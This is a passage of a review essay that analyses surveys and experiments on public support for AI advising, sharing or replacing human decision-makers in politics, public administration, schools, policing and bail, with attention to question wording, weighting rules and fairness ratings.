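In the UK, graduates rated assistance 0.29 points higher than non-graduates did and replacement 0.09 points lower, with age, gender, trust, ideology and willingness to take risks held constant. The difference on replacement was not significant. When Pickering and colleagues also held attitudes to AI constant, the gap on assistance shrank to 0.13 and was only marginally significant, while the gap on replacement grew to 0.16 and became significant. The likeliest explanation is that British graduates think better of AI, which raises their support for both assistance and replacement. They are more reluctant to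 hand over political decisions than non-graduates who like AI equally well.

The two gaps can be combined because the same people answered both questions. Without the controls for AI attitudes, support fell by 0.29 + 0.09 = 0.38 points more among British graduates than among other Britons when the question moved from assistance to replacement. The average fall was 0.72 points and 41% of the sample had degrees, which implies a fall of about 0.94 points for graduates and 0.56 for everyone else. The 0.38-point difference has a margin of error of at most about 0.2 points, so it is much more certain than the 0.09-point gap on replacement alone.

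### The polls that put AI in parliament

Support for replacing politicians looks much higher in a well-known set of polls from IE University in Spain. The university's press release about a January 2021 survey by its Center for the Governance of Change was headlined *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The survey covered 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China.

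*European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), from the Center for the Governance of Change, asked people what they thought of a plan to cut the size of their national parliament and hand the vacated seats to an AI algorithm, which would use their data "to maximise your interests". The plan would not replace the whole parliament. Among Europeans, 16% were strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour, which gives the headline figure of 51%.

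This wording combines several issues. People could say yes because they wanted fewer politicians, as König pointed out, or because they liked the promise that the algorithm would serve their interests. They could say no because they didn't want the algorithm to have their data. The report lists no neutral answer, so people with no opinion had to lean one way or the other.

The proposal is also closer to co-decision than to replacement, because the AI would get only the departing members' seats. If it held a tenth of the votes, the human members could still outvote it. The press release did not mention that the proposal offered fewer politicians, and it presented giving a few seats to an algorithm as replacing all human parliamentarians.

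Two years earlier, the Center for the Governance of Change had asked a simpler question and found much less enthusiasm. Its *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019. The question was how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country", and it did not mention parliamentary seats or fewer politicians. Only 25% were somewhat or totally in favour, although the report's national figures average 29%.

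Six countries took part in both surveys:

| Country | In favour of AI making important decisions, 2019 | In favour of fewer parliamentarians and AI in their seats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| UK | 31% | 31% |

With roughly 250 to 320 people per country in each survey, changes of less than about eight points could be due to chance. The rises in the first four countries are far larger. The offer of fewer politicians seems the best explanation, especially in Italy, where voters had approved cutting the size of parliament by about a third four months before the 2021 survey. The rises might instead reflect a real change of mind during the pandemic or the move to a different survey panel, but it is hard to believe that support for government by AI suddenly rose by 40 points in Spain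 with no rise in the UK.

Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Researchers could do so by asking a random half of a sample about cutting the number of parliamentarians without involving AI. But the explanation fits König's finding that political disaffection barely predicts support for replacement. If resentment of politicians lay behind the 51%, it should matter less in a survey that did not offer to remove any of them.

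The contrast is sharpest in Germany. In January 2021, 46% of the Germans in the IE University survey favoured the algorithmic seats. Seven months later, König found that only about 10% were at or above the midpoint of the scale on replacing politicians. The missing neutral option cannot explain the whole gap, because König's 10% already includes people who chose the midpoint.

### American and global polls since 2025

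Some newer polls also find substantial support for giving AI government power, but they cover only one role for AI. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* describes a poll of likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to The Washington Times (2025), the question was whether, if AI continued to improve, respondents would back a plan to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system control of "the majority of public policy decisions". Of those polled, 41% supported the plan, including 21% who supported it strongly, and 49% opposed it.

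This is much closer to a sovereign role than the IE University question was, though it still leaves some decisions with humans. It also assumes that AI will get better, and it ties the AI's gain to lawmakers' loss of power. Without a question about AI that only advises, there is no way to tell how many of the 41% would have been satisfied with that.

Pew Research Center (2025) found far less support with a different question. In June 2025 it asked 2,505 American adults how much of a role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Only 4% wanted a big role and 23% a small one, while 60% wanted none and 13% were not sure. By comparison, 12% of the same people wanted AI to have no role in forecasting the weather, and 66% wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love.

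Age alone does not explain the gap between the two American polls. More than a third of American adults are under 40, so 41% of that group would make up about 14% of all adults even if nobody older agreed. That is more than three times the 4% who told Pew that AI should have a big role. Rasmussen polled likely voters rather than all adults, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Pew also let people choose a "small role" without defining it, so the 23% may include both people who want AI to advise politicians and people who would let it settle minor matters alone.

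The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. CIP warns that its sample does not represent any country's population. Agreeing with the statement also does not imply support for handing power to AI, since a person can think an AI would choose better policies and still want to be governed by people they can vote out.

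## Sharing the decision and how much weight people give the algorithm

Most polls on AI in government ask about a machine that helps politicians or one that replaces them. A government could also count an algorithm's verdict as part of the decision. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere, Van Severen and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of how much weight people in the UK would give AI compared with politicians, citizens and experts. The question of weight comes from earlier research on company managers, *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021).

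### Four arrangements that "hybrid" can mean

Splitting a decision by percentage is one of at least four ways to combine a human and an algorithm. Suppose a school's algorithm recommends rejecting a child. An admissions officer might have to approve the rejection before it takes effect. The officer might instead read the algorithm's score alongside a teacher's report and a letter from the parents, and decide how much weight to give each. A third option is for the officer to confirm nearly every recommendation and step in only when something looks wrong. Finally, the city might combine the officer's score with the algorithm's, giving each a fixed percentage of the total weight.

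The table groups the main studies by arrangement. It includes experiments on decisions about individuals that compare high and low human involvement, and an experiment on permit applications that varies the share of human input.

| Arrangement | What happens when they disagree | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm proposes and a human approves | The human can reject the proposal and may be able to change it | The hybrid budget in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Germany, 2019); the wind power sites in Lünich and colleagues (Germany, 2022) |
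| A human treats the algorithm's output as one input | The human decides and can ignore the output | AI that helps members of parliament, in König (Germany, 2021) and in Pickering and colleagues' parliamentary survey (UK and Japan, 2024); AI that gives advice, in Haesevoets and colleagues (UK) |
| A human usually follows the algorithm | The algorithm's result stands unless the human makes an exception | Low-involvement versions in the experiments on individuals |
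| Each side has a percentage of the decision | It depends on how the percentages are combined | The managerial research by Haesevoets and colleagues; the UK studies by Haesevoets and colleagues; the permit experiment; IE University's question about AI in some parliamentary seats (11 countries, 2021) |

A human can have the final say and still lose a good deal of control to whoever writes the proposal. Suppose a planner wants four wind turbines in a district that has none, and an algorithm proposes seven. If the planner can only accept or reject the plan, the planner accepts it, because seven is closer to four than zero is. A planner who could amend the plan would build four. EU institutions had this power to amend in the budget experiment, which may have made its hybrid more acceptable than a take-it-or-leave-it version would have been.

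"Usually follows" describes how officials behave, and they may have the same legal powers as officials who often disagree with the software. Someone who reads that a human "reviews" each recommendation has to guess how often the reviewer changes anything. Two people could therefore rate the same description differently because one imagines a reviewer who considers each case carefully and the other imagines one who approves recommendations routinely.

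Research on companies has its own classification. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a study of managers from Jinan University in China, uses three structures that Shrestha and colleagues proposed in 2019. AI may have full authority, assist managers without any right to decide, or join the group as a "member" whose decision counts towards the outcome. This clearly separates advice from a vote. But it puts an official who ignores most recommendations in the same category as one who follows nearly all of them, since the AI has no right to decide in either case.

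These differences may help explain why experiments on hybrids disagree. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, in which people found a combination of human and algorithm fairer than either alone when the decision was complex. They also cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues, in which people rated human decisions fairer than hybrid ones. Lünich and colleagues attribute such conflicts to context, but the exact division of authority could also matter.

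### From managers to citizens

*Trust and AI weight* reports that when managers could choose how to divide the weight between human decision-makers and AI, they were willing to give AI about 30% and preferred to keep the other 70% for themselves.

*Trust and AI weight* then looked at why some managers give AI more weight. Among 111 managers who considered a recruitment task, those who trusted AI more were more willing to work with it and gave it more weight. In a second survey, which asked 210 managers about evaluating employees' performance, trust was less strongly linked to willingness to work with AI among those who thought AI had more free will, meaning that it sets its own goals and changes its intentions. These associations suggest that seeing AI as an independent colleague, rather than a capable tool, may make some managers less willing to work with it.

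People who are asked how much weight AI should have in a public decision are dividing someone else's power. A manager who gives AI 30% of a hiring decision gives up some of their own control, while a citizen who gives AI 25% of a budget decision takes that share from politicians. The citizen's answer could therefore reflect confidence in AI or a wish to limit politicians.

Politicians also get their authority from voters, as Lünich and colleagues point out, while a manager's authority comes from the company. A company can give software a vote if its owners think it will improve hiring. In a democracy, an AI's vote dilutes the votes of elected politicians, whom citizens can remove. A government that shares power with AI therefore has to justify both the quality of the decisions and the transfer of authority.

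People may also prefer shared decisions in general. In *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions*, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets (2025) ran two studies that did not involve AI and found that people wanted politicians, citizens and experts all to have a say in policy. A modest share for AI could partly reflect this general preference, which would make it weaker evidence of attitudes to AI than it seems.

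People who work in government are also wary of AI, even for decisions about their own organisation rather than the public. *AI adoption in public administration* reports an experiment with public sector managers and other employees, in which scepticism was the prevailing attitude towards using AI for internal management.

### What people in the UK wanted

UK participants in a study by Haesevoets and colleagues preferred AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They wanted it to give these people input and advice rather than decide by itself. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The article's digital identifier dates from 2023, so the participants must have answered no later than that year.

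*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports that more than 60% of participants in the UK research would approve of a model that gave AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. People were more willing to give AI some weight in technical tasks, but still preferred to defer to experts. *Trust and AI weight* puts the preferred share for AI at 25–30% across the managerial and UK research, although it describes both as being about managerial decisions.

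The 60% looks high next to a representative German survey, cited by Lünich and colleagues, in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. The two surveys differ in country, sample and question. UK respondents were told that politicians would keep three quarters of the weight, whereas someone asked only about "using AI" might imagine it taking over. People may also approve of giving AI a 25% share and still prefer politicians to decide without it.

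The average share people would give AI may not match what any of them want. If half of a sample would give AI no weight and the other half would give it 50%, the average is 25%, which nobody chose. A government that adopted the average would give AI more weight than the first group wanted and less than the second group wanted. The approval figure is more useful because it measures how many people would accept a particular split, though up to two in five did not approve of it.

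The UK participants thought AI contributed less to a decision's legitimacy than politicians, citizens or experts do. They thought that AI, like experts, contributed more to good results (output legitimacy) than to citizens' influence or a proper process. This fits the EU budget experiment, where moving from politicians to AI alone lowered ratings of expected results the least and perceived voice the most. People seem to see AI roughly as they see experts, as a source of competence with no mandate from voters, but to think less of it.

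Despite that resemblance, people who want more experts in government may not accept AI instead, as König's results for Germans with technocratic views showed. Besides being competent, a human expert can explain a recommendation or take the blame for it.

### Decisions with more or less ideological charge

Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people considered AI less suitable for ideologically charged decisions than for others. These are decisions that people disagree about because they have different political values. Setting the number of refugees a country admits would be highly charged, for instance, while scheduling road repairs usually would not.

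*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), which compared the UK and Japan, reports a related result: support for AI fell as decisions went from routine to complex or discretionary. This may be a different effect from that of ideological charge, because complexity and ideological charge don't always go together. Working out a company's tax bill may be very complex without dividing left from right, while deciding which flag to fly over a town hall is simple but can be very divisive. A study would have to vary both features independently to show which of them makes people more reluctant to use AI.

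In the German vaccine experiment, an unpopular choice reduced legitimacy as much when a commission made it as when an algorithm did. Both this and the UK finding could be right, because the UK participants judged how suitable AI was, while the Germans judged a decision that had already been made. People may say in advance that AI should not be used for divisive matters, then object mainly to the result once they see a decision they dislike.

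The UK answers are also at least three years old, and opinion may have changed. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two Swiss surveys of 1,514 and 1,488 people, taken before and after ChatGPT's release. Acceptance of AI fell and demand for human oversight rose. If UK opinion moved the same way, people there might now give AI less than a quarter of the weight in a decision.

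### Advice can have a weight of 25% too

In the UK results, people gave AI some weight but wanted it to advise. These answers seem to conflict, because officials may ignore advice, which gives it no formal weight. Both answers make sense if people understood weight as influence. They might have meant that officials should take AI seriously but rely more on their own judgement.

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by how far it moves a person's judgement:

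weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an official plans to spend €100,000 on flood defences, and an algorithm recommends €140,000. The official settles on €110,000. The weight of the advice is (110,000 − 100,000) ÷ (140,000 − 100,000), or 25%. The official had the final say and could have stayed at €100,000.

A binding formula would give the same answer here, since 0.75 × €100,000 + 0.25 × €140,000 is also €110,000. But under the formula, the official would have to spend the extra €10,000 even after discovering that the algorithm had used an old flood map. Someone who tells a researcher that AI should have "25%" could mean either arrangement.

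### Why a percentage does not settle who wins

Even when the algorithm's weight is binding, who wins a disagreement also depends on how many people vote, how often they agree and how large a majority they need.

Suppose a council votes yes or no on a new bypass, and a proposal needs more than half the vote to pass. The politicians vote as a single bloc with 75% of the weight, and an AI has the other 25%. If the politicians vote yes and the AI votes no, the bypass wins by 75 to 25. If they vote the other way round, it loses by the same margin. The AI's vote can never change the result, so it has no more power than it would as an adviser.

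If the politicians' 75% is divided equally between two officials, each has 37.5%. They win when they agree, but when they disagree they tie, and the AI's 25% breaks the tie. If the officials disagree about 30 proposals out of 100, the AI settles those 30, which is more than its nominal share. Any two of the three voters can outvote the third, so the AI has as much formal voting power as each official, despite having a third less weight.

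A different majority rule would give AI a veto with the same 25% weight. Suppose the politicians again vote as a single bloc, but a proposal now needs 80%. Their 75% is no longer enough, so AI can block anything they propose. They can also block anything AI supports, which makes this true co-decision.

| Voters and weights | Share needed to pass | What AI's 25% does |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians as one bloc 75%, AI 25% | More than 50% | Never changes the result |
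| Two officials 37.5% each, AI 25% | More than 50% | Breaks every tie between the officials |
| Politicians as one bloc 75%, AI 25% | At least 80% | Can block any proposal |

When a decision combines scores rather than votes, an algorithm with only a quarter of the weight can overrule a panel. Suppose a school admits children who score at least 60 out of 100, with 75% of the score from a panel and 25% from an algorithm. The panel gives a child 70 and would admit her, but the algorithm gives her 20. Her final score is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5, so the school turns her away. If the panel had given her 80 or more, she would have reached 60 even with a zero from the algorithm.

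The algorithm's influence also grows if the panel gives everyone similar scores. For example, the panel might have three quarters of the official weight and scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the algorithm has one quarter and a standard deviation of 20. After weighting, the standard deviations become 1.5 and 5 points. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the algorithm accounts for 5² ÷ (1.5² + 5²), or about 92%, of the variation in the final scores, and the panel has almost no effect on which children rank highest.

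People who approve of giving AI 25% of the weight have therefore not necessarily agreed to any of these outcomes. To find out what they would accept, researchers could describe disagreements, such as one in which the panel wants to admit a child and the algorithm does not, and ask whose view should prevail. Anyone who always answers "the panel" wants the algorithm only to advise, whatever percentage they chose.

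### Nobody in these studies could veto the algorithm and be vetoed by it

None of the studies discussed here tests co-decision, in which a human and an algorithm must both agree. The closest is IE University's proposal to give an algorithm some seats in parliament, where it would have votes but no guaranteed veto.

People sometimes like sharing power this way when the other party is human. In *Shifting the power balance?*, people judged four ways for a local government to decide what to do with an abandoned school building. They considered participatory decisions more legitimate than leaving the matter to elected representatives, and most clearly preferred co-decision between the government and citizens. This is weak evidence about algorithms, because co-decision gives citizens influence that they don't gain from an algorithm's veto.

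An experiment on co-decision would need to specify which decisions each side can block. Suppose an officer and an algorithm each wrongly reject 10% of eligible children, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to agree before the school rejects a child, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of eligible children lose their places. If both have to agree before it admits one, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% do. The officer and the algorithm would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would bring these figures closer together. Parents would still have good reason to welcome a veto on rejections and fear a veto on admissions, and they could not tell which they were getting from a description that only mentioned "shared authority".

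Studying co-decision would also help explain why acceptance falls when an algorithm decides alone. Moving from advising to deciding alone gives the algorithm binding power and removes the human's veto, so existing comparisons cannot separate the two changes. A mutual veto gives the algorithm binding power but still lets the human block a decision. If people rated this arrangement about as highly as advice, the loss of the human veto would be the likelier cause of the fall. If they rated it almost as low as a decision by the algorithm alone, they would probably be objecting to a machine having any binding power.

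## Decisions about individuals: policing, schools, refugees and courts

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested if the public cares whether an official with the final say studies every case or passes on nearly everything an algorithm recommends. Most studies change how much work the human does and whether the human can overrule the algorithm at the same time, but this experiment separates them. It also concerns decisions about particular people, such as a child's application to a school, rather than budgets or wind farms.

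### Four ways to decide

The 1,598 participants were Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach do not say when they collected the answers, but the results also appear in a discussion paper, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022), dated six months before the release of ChatGPT. The sample was not representative of the country, as 63% were men, more than half were under 35, and nearly four in five had at least a four-year degree.

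Hermstrüwer and Langenbach randomly assigned each person to one of four procedures, with about 400 people in each group. Everyone then read about that procedure in three settings, in random order:

- **Policing:** the police assess the risk of violent assaults and decide whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons.
- **Schools:** an admissions board estimates whether an applicant will graduate, then accepts or rejects the applicant.
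- **Refugees:** a case manager estimates whether a refugee will find work in a particular place and decides where in the country the refugee will live.

The table gives the wording for the police. The other two settings used almost the same sentences.

| Procedure | Who analyses the case material | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The officer | The officer, who "has discretion in this decision" |
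| High human involvement | The algorithm and the officer, in every case | The officer, who has discretion; the decision "will never be based on the computer algorithm alone" |
| Low human involvement | The algorithm in every case, the officer in "some cases" | The officer, who has discretion; the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone" |
| Algorithm alone | The algorithm | The algorithm; the officer "cannot override the decision" and "has no discretion" |

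The algorithm has an advisory role in both of the middle procedures. When it decides alone, its role is sovereign, more clearly so than in the EU budget experiment, where two commissioners still had to sign. Even then, the board still interviews the applicant and the case manager still interviews the refugee. A fully automated process with no interview might have scored lower.

After each setting, participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Each participant saw only one procedure and did not learn the outcome of any case.

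### What a human check is worth

| Procedure | All settings | Policing | Schools | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| High human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Low human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

In all three settings, high human involvement scored highest and the algorithm alone scored lowest, although in policing the human alone did no better than the algorithm alone. The next table gives the size of each step, with p-values in brackets where the article's text reports them.

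| Step | All settings | Policing | Schools | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone to high involvement | +0.31 (p < 0.001) | +0.51 (p < 0.001) | +0.14 (p = 0.211) | +0.29 (p = 0.004) |
| High to low involvement | −0.36 (p < 0.001) | −0.28 (p = 0.013) | −0.43 (p < 0.001) | −0.35 (p < 0.001) |
| Low involvement to algorithm alone | −0.20 (p = 0.031) | −0.24 (p = 0.199) | −0.16 | −0.23 (p = 0.165) |
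| Human alone to low involvement | −0.05 (p = 0.168) | +0.23 (p = 0.288) | −0.29 (p = 0.004) | −0.06 (p = 0.582) |
| Human alone to algorithm alone | −0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.01 (p = 0.883) | −0.45 (p < 0.001) | −0.29 (p = 0.055) |

The p-values for all settings combined make the results look somewhat more certain than they are, because the test counts each person's three answers as if they came from three people. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran regressions that allow for this. In these, high involvement still scored higher than the other procedures, and the algorithm alone still scored lower than low involvement (p = 0.017).

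The score falls by 0.36 points when the official's involvement goes from high to low, even though the official's formal powers stay the same. People evidently want the official to look at the case, not just to have the right to. The score falls by another 0.20 points when the algorithm decides alone, although its result would usually have stood anyway under low involvement. People therefore seem to place some value on the official having the final say, even when the official seldom uses it. The first drop is larger, but the difference between the two is well within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show whether looking at the case or having the final say matters more.

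These effects are modest. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume a standard deviation of 1.55 in one of their calculations. On that assumption, the effect of losing the final say would be about an eighth of a standard deviation. The total fall from high human involvement to the algorithm deciding alone is 0.56 points, or 9% of the scale. In the EU budget experiment, throughput legitimacy fell by 7% of the scale when the AI decided alone.

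Adding an algorithm made decisions about individuals seem fairer in one experiment, but in the other an AI-drafted EU budget seemed no fairer than one that politicians wrote themselves. This may be because the AI took over the drafting of the budget, whereas an algorithm used with high human involvement only adds a second analysis and the official still does all the work. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out, this defeats one of the main purposes of automation. A school board that bought the software to save time would have to stop analysing every application, and would then be using the procedure that people rated 0.36 points lower.

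All four averages are above the midpoint of 4, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach take as a sign that people find every procedure acceptable. That is generous, because a fairness rating does not measure acceptance, and paid online workers may simply give high ratings. The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT, after which demand for human oversight rose, at least in Switzerland.

### "No difference" between a human and light supervision

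Overall, people rated low involvement by an algorithm almost the same as a human deciding alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that the public is fairly open to delegating decisions, and that automation may be less disruptive than legal debates suggest.

The discussion paper called the two procedures "equally fair", while the later journal article says only that people did not perceive them as differently fair. The later wording is better because the margin of error, on a rough calculation, is about 0.2 points. Low involvement could therefore plausibly be about a quarter of a point less fair, which is as large as the measured gap between the human alone and the algorithm alone.

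The average also hides differences between settings. Low involvement scored 0.29 points below the human alone in schools, a clear fall, but 0.23 points above it in policing, which could be chance. These differences nearly cancel out. A school authority that relied on the overall result would conclude that parents do not mind if its board checks only some applications, although the school results suggest that they do.

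### Why policing is different

A human police officer deciding alone scored 4.51, compared with 5.00 for a human case manager and 5.15 for an admissions board. The algorithm's scores varied much less, from 4.50 in policing to 4.71 for refugees. People therefore seem to object mainly to an officer deciding alone, but they also seem to dislike the searches themselves, since the algorithm too scored lowest in policing.

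Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced Americans' trust in the police. This is plausible, but they did not measure that trust. The settings also differ in other ways. A search of everyone in an area affects people nobody suspects of anything, while the other two decisions follow an interview with the person concerned. A board makes the admissions decision, and a board might seem fairer than one person whatever the subject. An experiment could test this by giving the school decision to a single head teacher.

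If distrust of the official is the reason, the public's attitude to an algorithm depends partly on whom it would replace. But even in policing, people wanted to keep the officer, rating an officer who always checks the algorithm half a point higher than either alone. Perhaps they expected the algorithm to limit the officer's prejudice and the officer to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

### How far beliefs about accuracy explain the gaps

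Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also tested whether people dislike an algorithm deciding alone because they expect it to make more mistakes. They asked how accurately the authority would assess the risk or the chance of success, again from 1 to 7. People expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the human alone, with averages of 4.83 and 4.90 that are not significantly different. High involvement averaged 5.20 and low involvement 5.01.

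A *mediation analysis* splits the effect of a procedure into two parts. One part runs through a third factor, in this case expected accuracy, and the other does not. The part that runs through accuracy is:

indirect effect = change in expected accuracy × change in fairness for each extra point of expected accuracy

Suppose that people who expect one point more accuracy rate a procedure 0.7 points fairer. The 0.7 is invented, but the other figures come from the averages above. All gaps are relative to the human deciding alone.

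| Procedure | Gap in expected accuracy | Part of the fairness gap due to accuracy | Total fairness gap | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High human involvement | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Low human involvement | +0.11 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Algorithm alone | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The actual analysis showed the same pattern. Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of the advantage of high involvement, and the rest was only marginally significant (p = 0.063). People seem to like the combination largely because they think two analyses are better than one. For the algorithm alone, expected accuracy did not significantly explain the fairness gap. The gap was about as large with accuracy held constant as without, so people who expected the algorithm to be as accurate as a human still found it less fair.

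Low algorithmic involvement looks worse once accuracy is held constant, and the penalty is marginally significant (p = 0.067). People gave it some credit for accuracy, but this was roughly offset by something else they apparently disliked about it. This is another reason not to treat it as equivalent to a human decision.

The analysis may exaggerate how much perceived accuracy contributes to the advantage of high involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach randomly assigned the procedures but not people's beliefs about accuracy, and they asked about fairness first. Someone who had just called a procedure fair may have called it accurate to be consistent. A better test would tell people how accurate each procedure is.

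Participants who identified as Black or African American expected the procedures to be more accurate than other participants did. Their average was 5.65 across all the procedures, compared with 4.75 for others, and 5.34 for the algorithm alone, compared with 4.68. This may be surprising given concern about racial bias in algorithms, but the participants were online workers, so the result is weak evidence about Black Americans in general.

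### When public employees prefer the algorithm

Nagtegaal (2021), *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, asked public employees to judge decisions that their own managers might make about them. Nagtegaal expected their views to depend on the decision's complexity, and ran two experiments, with 109 employees in the Netherlands and 126 in the UK. The article appeared in January 2021, so the responses date from 2020 or earlier.

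According to *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, Université Laval's French-language summary of the research, each Dutch employee judged one simple and one complex decision, with the same randomly chosen arrangement of manager and algorithm in both. British employees judged every arrangement. One simple decision was setting an employee's daily expense allowance, and one complex decision was evaluating an employee's performance. In the combined arrangement, a manager confirmed the algorithm's decision.

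For simple decisions, employees thought the process was fairer when an algorithm decided. They saw managers as subjective and biased, and algorithms as objective. For complex decisions, they preferred a manager, with or without an algorithm, to an algorithm alone. Some explained that managers can use emotional intelligence, which algorithms lack.

Accounts of the combined arrangement differ. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach write that it fell between the other two but was not statistically different from the manager alone. According to Université Laval's summary, it improved perceived fairness for simple decisions and did not reduce it for complex ones. Nagtegaal concludes in the abstract that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision can make complex decisions seem fairer too.

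Most of these findings are compatible. If employees rank the algorithm first for simple decisions and the manager last, a combination in the middle is an improvement on the manager. The findings conflict on whether the combination scores slightly above or slightly below a manager alone for complex decisions, and the experiments were too small to settle that. If the 109 Dutch employees were divided evenly among three arrangements, each group had about 36. The margin of error on a difference between two groups that size is nearly half a standard deviation, which is larger than any of the effects in the American experiment.

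The reversal itself is more convincing, because the same people judged both types of decision. It also partly fits the American results. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that crime may be the easiest of their three outcomes to predict, followed by a refugee's employment and then a child's success at school. The human's advantage over the algorithm rises in the same order, from 0.01 points to 0.29 and then 0.45. But three settings could easily fall in that order by chance, and they differ in much more than complexity.

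Nagtegaal's participants also knew what managers are like to work for, and some may have had a particular manager in mind. This gave them more reason to suspect favouritism than a parent who has never met the admissions board. All the participants worked in offices or customer service, so teachers, nurses and police officers might answer differently.

### A judge who follows a computer program

Some American courts use algorithms to help set bail, the money a defendant pays to stay out of jail until trial. The algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge makes the decision. In 2018, no jurisdiction let a computer make the final decision about bail or a sentence, according to *Big Data, Machine Judges* (Simmons, 2018).

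Simmons asked about 600 people on Mechanical Turk to judge the case of John Smith, a construction worker charged with armed robbery. Smith had two earlier convictions and had once failed to appear for trial. Simmons randomly varied the bail ($4,000 or $20,000) and how the judge set it. In one version, a judge with over ten years' experience considered all the relevant factors. In the other, a program compared Smith with hundreds of thousands of past defendants, and the judge "accepts the program's assessment".

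| | Judge alone, $4,000 | Judge and program, $4,000 | Judge alone, $20,000 | Judge and program, $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 142 | 147 | 145 | 144 |
| Process was very fair to Smith | 59% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Process was somewhat fair to Smith | 25% | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Bail was about right | 29% | 35% | 51% | 49% |

Adding the first two answers, 84% and 81% called the process fair at the two bail amounts when the judge acted alone, compared with 80% and 83% when the judge followed the program. Simmons did not report a significance test. Across both bail amounts, the share works out about one percentage point lower with the program, with a margin of error of about six points. The program therefore did not greatly reduce perceived fairness, but it could have reduced it slightly. When bail was $4,000, the share who called the process very fair was nine points lower with the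 program, although that could be due to chance.

Simmons chose the bail amounts so that almost everyone would disagree with them, and so could not call the process fair merely because they liked the outcome. The identical pie chart in the budget experiment served a similar purpose. To choose the amounts, Simmons used a separate group, who had not heard of any decision and suggested a median bail of $10,000. The approach worked for the $4,000 bail, which about three in five people thought was too low. But half thought $20,000 was about right, so their ratings of the process may partly reflect approval of the result.

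At the end, Simmons asked people why they found the process fair or unfair. Of the 286 who had read about the program and gave an answer, only 60 mentioned the program. Three quarters of them saw it as a point in favour, usually because they thought a computer would be less biased than a judge. Most of the critics wanted a person to do the thinking, or doubted that a program could allow for unusual circumstances. The other 226 did not mention the program, which suggests that it did not alarm them, but they had also read a detailed story about an armed robber that gave them many other things to write about.

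Simmons describes the survey as a best case for algorithms. People read that the program had "a high degree of accuracy" and never saw it make a mistake. The judge also agreed with it, and the text mentioned no independent analysis, so the arrangement was closer to low than to high human involvement. In the American experiment on schools, policing and refugees, responses to low involvement were likewise hard to distinguish from responses to a human deciding alone.

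### When the judge could ask someone else

People viewed algorithms less favourably in an unpublished study from the same year. A. J. Wang of Yale Law School asked 3,369 people about a judge who consults a predictive algorithm, sentencing guidelines or a psychologist. Simmons reports that people considered the algorithm significantly less fair than the other two when they had no information about its accuracy. They also thought it was significantly less accurate.

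Wang presented this as evidence against Simmons's findings, but the two studies made different comparisons. Simmons compared a judge who had an algorithm's advice with a judge who had none, while Wang compared an algorithm's advice with other advice. Someone could think that a judge with an algorithm is as fair as a judge alone, and that a judge who listens to a psychologist is fairer than both. The judge still makes the decision in both studies, so Wang's result is evidence against algorithmic advice, not just against algorithms that replace judges.

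Unlike Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Wang told some people how accurate the options were. When the algorithm was more accurate than the guidelines or the psychologist, people preferred it 66% of the time. When it was only as accurate, they still disapproved of it. Accuracy therefore matters a good deal, but it is not people's only concern. This supports the mediation analysis in the American experiment and is stronger evidence, because Wang controlled what people knew about accuracy instead of asking what they believed.

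It may also explain why Simmons found so little difference. Everyone who read about the program also read that it was highly accurate, and more people might have objected without that sentence.

### An algorithm in the judge's place

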